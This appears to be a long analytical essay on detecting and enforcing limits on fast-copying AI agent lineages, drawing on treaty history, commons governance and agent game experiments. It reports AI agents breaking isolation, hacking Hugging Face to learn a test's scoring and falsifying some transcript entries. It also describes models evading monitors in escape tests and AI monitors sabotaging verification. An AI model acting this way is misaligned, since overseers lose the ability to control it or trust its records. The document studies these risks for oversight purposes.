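If the records were inconclusive, inspectors would have to visit. Parshall estimates that in many scenarios, about 30,000 inspections a year would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one site in a hidden network. The US workplace-safety agency carries out about that many. At an assumed $2,000 a visit, the programme would cost $60 million a year, far less than tracking every chip. But at that rate, inspectors would complete fewer than 6,000 visits in ten weeks. Parshall aims to find secret training projects within two years. That would be soon enough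 for a lineage that doubled yearly but much too late for one that doubled weekly.

Electricity records also show when people are at work or at home. Sacramento's utility gave the police lists of customers who averaged more than 3.8 kilowatts, about a seventh of what a 16-chip site uses. Parshall notes that US law gives businesses less protection from searches than it gives homes, so a scheme limited to commercial customers would be easier to defend.

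Even a perfect map of where electricity is used would not show what the chips were doing. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) finds that a power meter outside the chips can detect training hidden in a workload that the operator declared as only running a finished model. This would help enforce a ban on training, but a lineage can copy itself without training, and its power use might look like that of any popular AI service.

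Combining methods should reduce the number of violators that escape detection. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification: security features in chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, sensors that measure things like power, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. According to the paper, each could eventually verify compliance by itself. Governments could start using the last three soon, but the technical layers need much more research before they would stop a determined state. The proposal also covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, and a lineage that doubled weekly could outgrow any response in that time.

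Continuous monitoring would cover the long periods between visits. The MIRI draft calls for it at declared sites, and Scher and colleagues point to the nuclear inspectors' network of more than 1,400 cameras and 400 radiation and other sensors. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the nuclear system took decades to build and still has significant gaps.

### Payments and identities

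A lineage that rents its machines leaves billing records. At an assumed price of $2 an hour for each chip, 1,000 chips cost $48,000 a day and a million cost $48 million. Such payments could reveal growth within days, long before a new building would appear in satellite images. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that cloud companies verify their customers' identities, as banks do.

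Checking cloud customers' identities and recording what they rent would miss any lineage that owned its machines or had broken into someone else's. It may also be weak against capable models, since RepliBench tests whether a model can pass identity checks, and the leading models are best at obtaining money and computing power. Cloud companies would have to pay for the checks and keep records on every customer, including small firms and researchers who have done nothing suspicious.

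Only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include identity checks by cloud companies, and only two include financial intelligence. This makes sense for agreements that mainly restrict large training projects. An agreement to limit copying would probably need to rely much more on tracking payments.

Payment records identify a customer, but one lineage of copies could have thousands of customers. A register of agents, like the licence plates that Hadfield and colleagues propose, would show which copies belong to the same lineage and therefore how fast it is growing. If a lineage had a million copies running and each was replaced after an hour, the register would receive 24 million new entries a day. Software could process these at little expense, but the register would then hold a detailed record of whom each agent worked for.

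A registry would miss agents that nobody registered. Cloud companies could refuse to run unregistered agents, which would make a missing registration a warning sign. This would work only on machines whose owners cooperated. Scher and Thiergart suggest that developers could design AI systems to refuse to violate international agreements. They think this is probably feasible for current systems after a few years of research, but might be extremely difficult for more capable ones.

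### Reading what agents do

Monitoring behaviour can reveal a violation before the lineage has grown. The monitor, often another AI system, reads an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and left an unusually full record. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on six days that two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent at OpenAI. They studied more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning.

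OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another during a test of their hacking skills, but the agents found a way to communicate. More than 50 joined their main message board within a few hours of its first message. If "a few hours" means five, their number doubled roughly once an hour. Within five days there were about 1,200. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored.

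OpenAI had started all of these agents, and they recruited one another rather than copying themselves. A group can therefore grow much faster than any lineage within it, because every new member already has a machine to run on. Recruitment stops when no agents are left to recruit, but OpenAI had launched tens of thousands for these experiments.

The first messages appeared on the evening of 8 July and the attack began on 11 July, so a monitor that understood the messages as they arrived would have had more than two days' warning. The messages were hard to understand even afterwards. The three investigators had far too much material to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable. A small part of the activity was missing from the data. About 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained entries that the agents had falsified, though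 only on a small scale, so investigators would be safer with records that the agents could not alter.

In August 2026 AISI reported that agents in one of its own cybersecurity tests had gone beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. It paused its riskiest tests, tightened control of internet access and added real-time monitoring. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it was ready to resume most of its testing by 1 October. The response took one to two months, even though AISI is a specialist agency and controlled the whole experiment. In that time, a lineage that doubled weekly could use up half or more of its ten-week window.

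Monitoring may also be getting harder. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews, a literature review and AISI's own analysis to describe how the conditions that oversight depends on could weaken. AISI then tracked the properties that make monitoring possible while testing new models before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than expected.

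AISI's accompanying post, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, explains that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing down their reasoning. They are also getting better at controlling what their written reasoning shows when asked to. In tests where AISI told models to escape from weak simulated enclosures, recent models got past a monitor that saw only their actions more often than earlier ones did. Because the models were following instructions, the tests measure their ability to escape rather than any wish to. Enforcers would have to deal with agents that had both. AISI thinks other methods cannot yet fully replace reading a model's reasoning.

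### The price of watching everyone

Scher and Thiergart note that people can already run small models on a laptop, so if such models became dangerous, monitoring might have to extend to personal computers.

Bostrom considered surveillance on this scale in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which discusses technologies that would let a few people devastate civilisation. He imagines everybody wearing a "freedom tag", a collar with cameras and microphones. Software would interpret the recordings and pass anything suspicious to human officers. He calculates that if this cost about $140 per person a year, governments could watch the whole world for less than 1 per cent of its economic output. For 8 billion people, that would come to about $1.1 trillion a year. The $140 is a hypothetical price that assumes the technology becomes cheaper, and nobody offered it at the time.

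Shulman's police force of trusted copies, with perhaps as many officers as other residents, would use far more labour. He doesn't estimate its cost in money. If a monitor needs as much computing power as the mind it watches, monitoring takes half of the total computing power. If it needs a tenth as much, monitoring takes about 9 per cent, and if it needs a hundredth, about 1 per cent. These percentages stay the same as the population grows.

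METR's investigation gives a rough current price for close inspection. METR estimates that its investigation used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, or around $300 per transcript, for about a week of activity. At that rate, year-round inspection would cost $16,000 per agent, more than 100 times Bostrom's figure. Routine monitoring should be much cheaper than reconstructing a complex attack in detail, and the price will fall as AI gets cheaper to run. But cheaper AI would also let a lineage run more copies, so the total cost might not fall.

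Monitors could check a lineage by examining a small sample of its copies, because copies resemble one another. Suppose they examine one copy in a thousand each day, chosen at random. If a lineage has 1,000 copies, there is a 63 per cent chance that they will examine at least one of them on any given day, and a 99.9 per cent chance within a week. If each examination used as much computing power as the copy itself, monitoring would use a thousandth as much as all the copies together. But if the monitors could not recognise the danger in one copy, they would probably miss it in the rest. They would also need access to every machine on which the lineage ran.

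In the past, people were protected because governments could not hire enough officials to watch everyone. Cheap AI monitoring removes that limit. For digital minds, monitoring could be even more intrusive than Bostrom's collar, because the monitor might read their thoughts. Baker and colleagues would protect privacy by leaving small users alone, but this raises the minimum detectable size and so shortens the response window. Raising the minimum from 16 chips to 1,000 gives up about six doublings. That leaves ten years to respond if the lineage doubles yearly, but only ten weeks if it doubles weekly. A society that kept growth slow could therefore allow much more privacy.

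### Watching the monitors

An AI monitor may make mistakes or share the goals of the agents it watches. Scher and Thiergart warn that a system with bad goals might sabotage verification if it were put in charge of it.

Even a large number of monitors would need few overseers. If one overseer checks every hundred monitors, and the same ratio applies at each higher level, a million monitors need 10,000 overseers, 100 senior overseers and one at the top. That adds only about 1 per cent to the number of monitors, and people could fill the 101 most senior posts. But those people would know only what the lower levels reported, and if the lower levels all used the same model, they might all miss the same violation.

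Using models from different developers would reduce this risk, as would Shulman's joint inspection teams. If a monitoring device can also shut chips down, Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve its use.

Human monitors have conflicts of interest too. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it accepted free credits, and OpenAI could remove confidential information from its report. METR says that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators, and that this influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. An inspector with a legal right of entry would depend less on the goodwill of the company it inspects.

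More capable AI could also overwhelm the monitors. Scher and Thiergart cite a description in which today's most powerful cyber operations take about 1,000 people several years, with a budget of up to $1 billion. They suggest that a future operation might resemble the work of 100,000 AIs, each at least as able as a human expert. Defenders could use AIs too, but they could not replace the security hardware in millions of chips overnight. Scher and Thiergart think that trying to design methods now to withstand superintelligence is probably futile.

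### What would settle the question

Most published tests of self-replication record whether a system can make a copy. Researchers also need to measure how quickly a population of copies doubles on a closed network while defenders are removing them, and how much money each copy would have to earn to pay for its computer. If copies could not earn that much, the population would depend on stolen machines and would shrink as the owners recovered them.

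Governments could measure detection with blind trials. They would place test sites of 16, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 chips in ordinary buildings without telling the inspectors where, then record how many the inspectors found, how long it took and how many innocent sites they investigated. Researchers could run similar trials of behavioural monitors, using records that contain known violations. They would have to repeat these tests with each new generation of models and check whether monitors from different developers miss the same cases.

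The size at which a lineage becomes too large to stop is the hardest quantity to measure. Unannounced drills could help by measuring how long cloud companies and governments take to switch off a harmless test population, and what share of it survives. If a thousandth survived and doubled weekly, the population would regain its original size in ten weeks.

Together, these measurements would show how fast a lineage could grow and still be stopped. Suppose a lineage can double ten times between the first detectable sign and the point where it is too strong to stop. If the authorities need 30 days from that first sign to shut it down completely, they can stop it only if it takes more than three days to double. If they cut the delay to two days, they could stop a lineage that doubled every five hours.

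## Do enforcement regimes hold against cheats?

Catching a violator in time helps only if somebody then stops it. Stopping it may mean losing trade, risking a war or negotiating for years, so everyone who could act has a reason to hope somebody else will. Governments have faced this problem under several treaties, and researchers have recently begun to test how AI agents handle it in simple games.

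### Who pays for the punishment?

A free rider enjoys a shared benefit without helping to provide it. Punishing free riders burdens the punisher, so each party would prefer that another did it. Economists call this the second-order free-rider problem.

Suppose ten powers have agreed to limit copying, and a defector's growth will make each of them lose 10 units of resources. Stopping the defector takes 20 units. This would save the powers 100 units in total, but a power that acted alone would spend 20 to save itself 10. They could contribute 2 each, but then each would be tempted to skip its share.

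Cheaper enforcement helps less than one might expect. If stopping the defector costs only 2, each power would rather pay than let it grow, but would like it even better if somebody else paid. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. If n powers decide independently and all reason alike, the chance that nobody acts is

(c ÷ b)^(n ÷ (n − 1))

where c is the cost of acting and b is the loss that each power avoids if somebody acts. With a cost of 2 and a loss of 10, two powers both do nothing 4 per cent of the time, while ten powers all do nothing 17 per cent of the time. Adding possible enforcers makes it less likely that anyone enforces.

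The powers can avoid this by agreeing in advance whose turn it is. They can also avoid it if one of them has a very large stake. A power that would itself lose 50 will give up 20 to stop the defector, whatever the others do, but the others may then be unable to restrain that power if it cheats. Punishing members who fail to punish also works, but Boyd and Richerson showed that it can uphold a bad rule just as well.

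A potential cheat has to guess whether anyone will act. The threat deters it only if

d × e × F > G

where d is the chance of detection, e is the chance that somebody punishes a detected violation, F is the penalty and G is the gain from cheating. If inspectors catch 90 per cent of violations but governments act on only a tenth of those, the penalty must be more than 11 times the gain.

### The gas that stopped disappearing

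The Montreal Protocol of 1987 protects the ozone layer. It banned the production of CFC-11, a gas once common in insulating foam, from 2010. Old foam still leaks the gas, so scientists expected emissions to decline slowly. *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* (Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues, 2021) shows that the amount in the atmosphere fell by 0.8 per cent a year between 2002 and 2012, but by only 0.5 per cent a year between 2014 and 2018. Emissions started to rise in 2013 and averaged 67,000 tonnes a year from 2014 to 2016, about 13,000 tonnes a year more than in the decade to 2012.

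Scientists first reported the rise publicly in 2018. Dialogue Earth's *How we traced ‘mystery emissions’ of CFCs back to eastern China*, by researchers who worked on the problem, explains how they found the source. Monitoring stations on Jeju Island in South Korea and Hateruma Island in Japan recorded spikes of CFC-11 when polluted air arrived from nearby industrial regions, and the spikes had grown since 2013. The researchers used weather data to model the path of the air and traced the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Emissions there were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, which accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise.

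Field investigations by the New York Times and a campaign group, the Environmental Investigation Agency, seemed to confirm that firms were still making and using CFC-11 in 2018. The first generation of substitutes had become scarcer in 2013, and some foam makers may have used CFC-11 to avoid switching to the second.

China promised to crack down, and in 2019 global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes, to roughly their level before the rise. Chipperfield and colleagues attribute around 60 per cent of the fall to eastern China, though with a wide margin of error. They estimate that the unexpected emissions totalled between 120,000 and 440,000 tonnes and will delay the global recovery of the ozone layer by about five to sixteen months.

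The treaty held, but partly through luck. Its compliance system missed the illegal production for years, according to the trade publication Cooling Post. The researchers say they could not have found the source if the factories had been a few hundred kilometres further west or south.

A similar case under the same treaty remains unresolved. HFC-23 is a waste gas from the manufacture of a refrigerant, and an amendment to the treaty requires producers to destroy it as far as practicable. *Report of the Scientific Assessment Panel in response to Decision XXXVI/3* (Montzka, Burkholder and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the world emitted 14,200 tonnes in 2023, 11,400 to 12,800 tonnes more than official reports imply. About 5,600 tonnes came from eastern China, although China reported only 900 tonnes for the whole country.

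Measured and reported emissions agreed well for two decades until 2015, then diverged as a few countries began reporting that they were destroying much more of the gas. Those countries may have destroyed less than they reported, or there may be an unidentified source. Regional measurements account for only 43 per cent of global emissions, so scientists have known for years that something is wrong but have not been able to show governments exactly whom to pursue.

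### The Soviet laboratories

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no comparable network of sensors. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, explains that Britain's draft included inspections and a ban on research, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed both. At the end of 1971, a few months before the treaty was ready for signature, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme. The programme was illegal from 1975, when the treaty took effect.

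The Soviet programme was also enormous. *Nuclear blindness* (Davis, 1999) describes Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation with 52 sites and probably at least 50,000 staff at its height. Genuine civilian work never made up much more than 15 per cent of the activity at any site. Military laboratories employed perhaps another 15,000 people. The whole system could produce hundreds of tonnes of agents such as plague, anthrax and smallpox.

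Once the treaty was in place, Western governments largely stopped looking for violations. They closed intelligence desks, cut budgets and let their specialists retire or move to other work. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk. According to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat and refused to let independent scientists investigate. Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth thirteen years later.

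Proof of the Soviet biological weapons programme came in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its main laboratories, defected to Britain. American and British leaders and diplomats then pressed the Soviet government to end the programme as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Leitenberg found that the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, knew about the programme and repeatedly denied that it existed, and that military officials also lied to Gorbachev about it.

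Britain and the United States had other business with Gorbachev, including the reunification of Germany, that they probably did not want to endanger. In 1992 Russia agreed to open its military laboratories, but its negotiators stalled until the talks ended in 1996. The three main military sites had still not been opened in 2014. Experts disagree about what the programme achieved. Davis writes that missiles carrying plague were available before 1985, while Leitenberg found no evidence that the Soviet Union had such warheads.

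The Soviet Union may also have expected others to cheat. Davis thinks its leaders did not believe the United States would give up such weapons. American intelligence had used a double agent to tell them that a secret US programme was continuing, though Leitenberg doubts this influenced their decision.

### Caught early, stopped by nobody

North Korea's case suggests that better detection is not enough, because inspectors noticed the problem almost at once. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began inspections in 1992 under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which North Korea had joined in 1985. The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* describes how inspectors compared North Korea's plutonium declaration with their own analysis of the declared plutonium and of nuclear waste. The mismatch suggested that the country had more plutonium than it had declared.

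North Korea refused to let the inspectors visit two suspected waste sites and announced in March 1993 that it would leave the treaty. In April the IAEA referred the matter to the UN Security Council. The Council's response was mild. According to a United Nations account, it voted in May, with China and Pakistan abstaining, "to invite" North Korea to meet its obligations. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, a day before it would have taken effect.

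The next attempt relied on a reward. In 1994 the United States agreed to arrange for North Korea to receive two modern power reactors if it froze and eventually dismantled its existing ones. IAEA inspectors monitored the freeze, which lasted eight years. In October 2002 the United States announced that North Korea had admitted to a separate programme to enrich uranium. Fuel deliveries to North Korea stopped, and in December it cut the inspectors' seals and ordered them out. It announced its withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003. In April the Security Council expressed "concern". North Korea tested a nuclear weapon on 9 October 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions five days later, about fourteen years after the inspectors had found the mismatch.

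The sanctions did not end North Korea's programme. In September 2026, The Korea Times' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* (2026) reported that a new enrichment building at Yongbyon could hold up to 28 groups of centrifuges, and that the IAEA considered such activity a violation of Security Council resolutions. Two months later, AsiaOne's *IAEA says North Korea is expanding uranium-enrichment plant at Yongbyon* (2026) reported an extension to the older plant. The IAEA has had no inspectors in the country since 2009 and relies largely on satellite images, so it can still detect the violation, but this has not helped anyone stop it.

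### Weak cheats and strong ones

| | CFC-11 | Soviet biological weapons | North Korean nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| What exposed the violation | Air samples | A defector | Analysis of plutonium and waste |
| Delay before exposure | 5 years | 14 years after the treaty took effect | Months after inspections began |
| Gain from cheating | Cheaper or easier foam production | A secret strategic weapon | A nuclear deterrent |
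| Who cheated | Private firms | A superpower | A state willing to leave the treaty |
| Outcome | Emissions back down a year after publication | Military sites still closed in 2014 | First test in 2006, still expanding in 2026 |

Detection was necessary in all three cases, but in North Korea's it was not sufficient. The gain from cheating and the power of the cheat mattered at least as much. A foam maker stood to save some money, which a penalty such as closure could easily outweigh. North Korea's rulers may have regarded nuclear weapons as essential to their survival, in which case few penalties short of war would have been enough to deter them.

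The foam makers also lived under a government that could shut them down. China could send its own inspectors to the factories, without going to war or persuading the Security Council. The treaty worked by giving a state with police powers a reason to use them. When the cheat was itself a state, the other states had nobody to delegate enforcement to.

A lineage of AI agents that rents computers in a cooperative country would be in the foam makers' position. A lineage that a major government ran in secret would be more like Biopreparat, though it could probably hide in fewer buildings, with fewer people who might defect. Current proposals for AI treaties would have to deal with both cases.

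Delay would be far more dangerous with fast-copying agents than it was with CFC-11. Illegal factories do not copy themselves, so five years of cheating did roughly five times as much harm as one. A lineage of agents that doubled every year would grow 32-fold in five years and about 16,000-fold in fourteen years, the time between the exposure of North Korea's cheating and its first nuclear test.

Governments could remove the delay by making sanctions automatic, so that nobody had to decide whether they were worth imposing. Automatic sanctions would suit violations that are easy to prove. In the HFC-23 case they might punish the wrong country, since scientists still cannot explain most of the gap. Rules that nobody can suspend would also bring back the danger of lock-in.

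These three cases are too few to establish a general rule, and they leave out undiscovered violations and violations that the treaties deterred. The Non-Proliferation Treaty looks better if one counts the states that stayed in it. As of 2010, North Korea was the only party that had announced its withdrawal (International Peace Institute, 2010).

### When the users are the police

The ecologist Garrett Hardin argued in 1968 that people sharing a pasture would ruin it unless the state managed it or divided it into private property. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed that the users could also prevent this by writing and enforcing their own rules, as many communities had done. Assadi's examples include the fishers of Alanya, who took turns at the best spots; farmers in Switzerland and Japan who have protected common land this way for centuries; and farmers in Spain and the Philippines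 who share scarce water.

Alanya's fishing rotation largely avoids the second-order free-rider problem. A fisher whose turn it is to use a good spot will be there that morning anyway, so guarding it takes little extra effort, and that fisher is the first to lose if somebody else has taken it. The neighbours have a reason to help because they will want the same support when their turn comes.

Ostrom found that lasting arrangements for sharing a resource tended to have several features. It was clear who could use the resource, and the rules suited local conditions. The users could change the rules and hold the monitors accountable. Penalties began small and rose with repeated offences, and people could settle disputes cheaply. Outside governments let the users organise themselves.

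Several of these conditions would not hold for fast-copying agents. Limiting licences controls fishing because fishers can't copy themselves, but a licensed agent could make a thousand copies of itself within a day. Licences, like votes, would have to belong to a whole lineage, meaning an agent and all its copies.

Small first penalties would also be risky. They work in a village because they correct an honest mistake without starting a feud. But if the users warned an offending lineage that doubled weekly, fined it four weeks later and expelled it four weeks after that, it would grow 256-fold between the warning and the expulsion.

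A fisher also expects to live among the same neighbours for decades. Suppose cheating gains 5 at once but loses the cheat 1 a year in cooperation. Someone who stays for 20 years would lose 20 in total, more than the gain, while a lineage that expects to be too strong to punish in two years would expect to lose only 2. A locust is even harder to include, because it doesn't want to preserve the resource.

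Slow-growing agents that want the resource to last might manage it much as the fishers do. A limit on growth would restore several of Ostrom's conditions, but the agents would need a way to enforce it before they could rely on the rest.

### Bees, wasps and tumours

Some animals police one another. In a honeybee colony, the queen lays nearly all the eggs. Workers cannot mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs that develop into males. Other workers usually find and eat these eggs.

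In 2006 the biologists Tom Wenseleers and Francis Ratnieks compared honeybees with nine species of wasp. In species where policing destroyed workers' eggs more effectively, fewer workers laid eggs. Policing tended to be stricter, and egg-laying rarer, in species whose workers were less closely related, so close kinship did not explain the restraint. The pattern is what one would expect if policing caused the difference, but a comparison of ten species cannot prove that it did.

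The police bees also benefit from policing. A honeybee queen mates with many males, so most workers are half-sisters. A worker shares about a quarter of her genes with the queen's sons but only a little over an eighth with the average worker's sons. When she eats another worker's egg, she gets a meal and helps the queen's sons, who are her closer relatives. The second-order free-rider problem is mild when punishers gain at least as much as they lose by punishing.

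The body's policing of its own cells is less reassuring. Healthy cells carry genes that stop them from dividing, or make them destroy themselves, when their DNA is badly damaged. Immune cells kill many of the abnormal cells that remain. These defences usually hold for decades, but cancer becomes much more common with age. In 1954 Peter Armitage and Richard Doll found that death rates from many cancers rise with roughly the sixth power of age. At that rate, an 80-year-old's risk of dying from such a cancer in a given year is 64 times a 40-year-old's. They suggested that a cell lineage must go through about seven rare changes to become cancerous.

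Adding layers of defence delays cheats, but the layers need repair. Otherwise, a lineage that has got past five of seven safeguards may look harmless until it passes the last two. Tumours also adapt to the immune system, because it kills the cells it recognises and leaves the others to multiply. More aggressive policing doesn't always help, since an immune system that attacks too readily can destroy healthy tissue.

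The analogy with AI agents fails in several ways. Tumour cells change by accident, while an agent that plans could study all seven safeguards, practise against a copy of them and wait until it could defeat them all at once. It could also bribe or threaten the police. Nearly all tumours die with the patient, but a lineage of agents could move to another country's computers. Each new human body starts from a single cell, whereas a world authority would have to keep repairing itself.

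Because AI agents can plan, enforcers can also try to deter them by announcing a penalty, which a body can't do with a tumour. An agent that understands the penalty and believes the police will act may decide never to cheat, so the police might have less to do. Deterrence would still fail against an agent that expected to win.

### AI agents as enforcers

If AI agents come to run companies, armies and inspectorates, enforcement will depend on whether they are willing to punish. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) summarises fairly encouraging experiments with people, in which punishment by other players sustained cooperation and participants chose to move to groups that allowed punishment.

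Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, put AI agents through a similar test. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds and could choose between a group with sanctions and one without. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into its group's pool, which grew by 60 per cent before the members shared it equally. If all seven joined the same group, a contributed token produced 1.6 tokens for the group but returned only 0.23 to the contributor. In the group with sanctions, an agent could also spend one token to take three from another member or to give that member one.

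| Players | Average contribution out of 20 | Share of free riders | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in an earlier experiment | 18.3 | Near zero in the final rounds | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0 per cent | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0 per cent | 0.00 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51 per cent | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69 per cent | 0.60 |

The best groups of agents cooperated as well as people did, but they used rewards, while people mostly used punishment. The o1 models, which reason at length before answering, cooperated much less. In their explanations, o1-mini agents often worked out that contributing nothing would maximise their own payoff.

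Rewards may be a poor substitute for punishment on a larger scale. If 99 members out of 100 obey a rule, a reward scheme has to reward 99 of them, while a punishment scheme has to act against one. Rewards also cannot stop a locust unless the other members can offer it more than it would gain by expanding. But the heaviest punishers in the experiment, groups of o3-mini agents at the highest reasoning setting, earned about 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 they could have had by contributing nothing and punishing nobody. This result comes from a single run, so it may have been a fluke.

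*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found that letting AI agents punish one another lowered their final-round contributions by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens, depending on the size of the model. In the human version of the game, punishment raised final-round contributions by about 12 tokens. Agents that received punishment were no more likely to punish others in the next round, so they avoided the revenge that punished free riders sometimes take on cooperative people. But they do not seem to have treated punishment as a reason to behave better.

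Other experiments test whether agents can share a resource that can run out. In GovSim, a 2024 simulation, they typically manage a lake that holds up to 100 units of fish. According to *Theory of Scene* (2026), the agents choose their catches, whatever remains doubles up to the limit of 100, and the stock collapses if it falls below 5. Five agents can each take 10 units a round forever. If one of them takes 15 a round instead, the stock falls to 90, then 70, then 30, and the lake is empty in the fourth round.

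According to *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), most groups of agents in GovSim failed to preserve the resource. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes most of these failures to poor reasoning about long-term consequences, so more capable models might do better. But the o1 models' free riding suggests that reasoning can also lead an agent not to cooperate. Greater ability could therefore improve or worsen the results.

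In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents could propose and vote on rules for their fishery, and the simulation then applied the rules they adopted. This raised the chance that the whole group survived by 22.5 percentage points when fish were plentiful, but the advantage disappeared when the lake could not feed all five. Because the software applied the rules, no agent had to give anything up to enforce them. The experiment therefore supports automatic enforcement more than the idea that agents will police one another.

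None of these agents could copy themselves, and the stakes were tokens in a game. The 2025 experiment also used models far weaker than those of late 2026. The results are a reason not to assume that AI enforcers will behave like human ones, but they do not show how an agent trained for police work would act.

### Evidence still missing

The most useful experiment would let agents turn their winnings into copies of themselves. Researchers could vary how fast a cheat multiplies, how much it costs to punish, and how many agents could punish it. If cooperative groups reliably stopped cheats that doubled every few rounds, even when each member could leave the punishing to another, treaties among several powers would look more promising. If they succeeded only when one member was much stronger than the rest, that would support the case for a single authority. The cheats should be able to offer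 bribes. Some trials should also run for hundreds of rounds without a violation, to see whether the enforcers stop paying for patrols, as Western governments did after 1972.

Historians could test the lessons of the three treaties on a much larger sample. They would record how long each known violation of an arms-control or environmental treaty took to detect, what the cheat stood to gain, how powerful the cheat was, and whether anyone accepted a serious loss to stop the violation. The most important figure is the share of proven violations by powerful states that other states ended without a war. If that share is close to zero, a treaty on copying would need to keep its members from becoming that powerful.

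HFC-23 is a current test of whether the problem is detection or enforcement. More monitoring stations could show where the missing emissions come from. If emissions fall soon afterwards, as they did for CFC-11, the long delay was mainly a failure of detection. If governments learn which factories are responsible and the emissions continue, even a successful treaty that covers a waste gas rather than a weapon has trouble making a powerful member comply.

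Governments in an AI agreement could also rehearse enforcement with unannounced drills. Inspectors would report a mock violation in one country, and each of the other members would have to suspend a valuable computing contract within 48 hours, at its own expense. The share of members that complied would give a rough estimate of e, the chance that somebody acts, before a real defector had a reason to test it.

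## Can rules be enforced between the stars?

Governments could suspend a contract within 48 hours only because everyone involved is on one planet. The nearest star is a little over four light-years away, so news of a violation there would take more than four years to reach Earth. A police fleet travelling at 90 per cent of the speed of light would then need nearly five more years to get there. By then, a lineage that doubled every year would be about 500 times as large. For a violation in another galaxy, the wait could be millions of years.

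Punishment therefore comes too late to control agents that settle other stars. Enforcers would have to travel with the settlers, or the settlers would have to leave home already unable to break the rules.

### The frontier without rules

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) modelled a wave of colonisation in which nobody enforces claims to empty territory. Probes called "seeds" land at "oases" such as stars, build colonies and launch more seeds. Whoever reaches an empty oasis first keeps it. Colonists' values vary or change over time, and each colony chooses its own strategy.

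The number of a colony's seeds that survive to the next stop is

G = R ÷ (C × A)

where R is what the colony can spend on launching seeds, C is the price of each seed, and A is the number that must set out for one to survive the trip. The frontier moves at the highest average speed, counting time spent at each stop, for which G is at least 1.

Suppose a colony can launch 1,000 seeds after ten years of growth, and one in 100 survives to found a new colony, making ten in all. Some colonists could fly faster and lose more seeds, or leave earlier with fewer, and still have a descendant at the next stop. They would pull ahead of the rest. Colonists at the frontier would keep getting faster until each colony founded only one more on average, since any faster and they would die out. By then, almost all the resources they put into seeds would be lost on the way.

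Sturdier seeds would be extremely valuable in such a race. Hanson calculates that if only one plain seed in a trillion survives, a million seeds twice as penetrating would do as well as a trillion plain ones. Doubling the penetration again reduces the number needed to a thousand.

This outcome could arise even if nobody wanted it. A eudaemonic colony that reserved a tenth of its resources for music would fall behind the frontier. Hanson expects few colonists to remain far behind it, since those left behind would hurry to catch up. Large regions might therefore be nearly empty and full of unused resources. Patient settlers could perhaps use these resources, but his model leaves such settlers out because it gives all colonists the same preferences.

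The model also assumes that the race has lasted long enough for selection to determine who leads. In Shulman's version, the expansion of the universe ends the race before a tiny difference in speed can matter. Hanson's result is more worrying if good values slow colonists noticeably, or if colonists with good values must burn most of the resources they find to keep up.

### Catching the sooners

In March 1998, Hanson discussed enforcement with Wei Dai, who later challenged Christiano's argument about copying rivals' strategies. In his reply, *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), Hanson called violators "sooners", after the settlers who slipped into Oklahoma to claim land before it legally opened.

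Property rights, if they had any effect, would slow law-abiding colonists down. Sooners who slipped ahead would already be travelling at the fastest speed colonists can sustain, so pursuers would have to go faster than that and could not replace all their losses. Hanson therefore thought the resources needed to catch sooners would grow roughly exponentially with their lead. Suppose a pursuing fleet gains one light-year per generation but loses nine tenths of its ships each time. To close a lead of three light-years and have one ship left, it must start with 1,000 ships. A lead of six light-years takes a million ships, and a lead of nine takes a billion.

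Dai suggested that colonists in the same area could enforce the rules, and that everyone could attack the violators' descendants whenever they met them. Hanson answered that everyone would then have to treat every probe as an outlaw unless it could prove its ancestors came from legitimate colonies. Sooners who stayed ahead might not care. Dai also thought that colonists with common ancestors might keep the peace across large regions, so that violations happened only at the borders. Hanson accepted that this might help within a region, but each region would still fear falling behind its neighbours.

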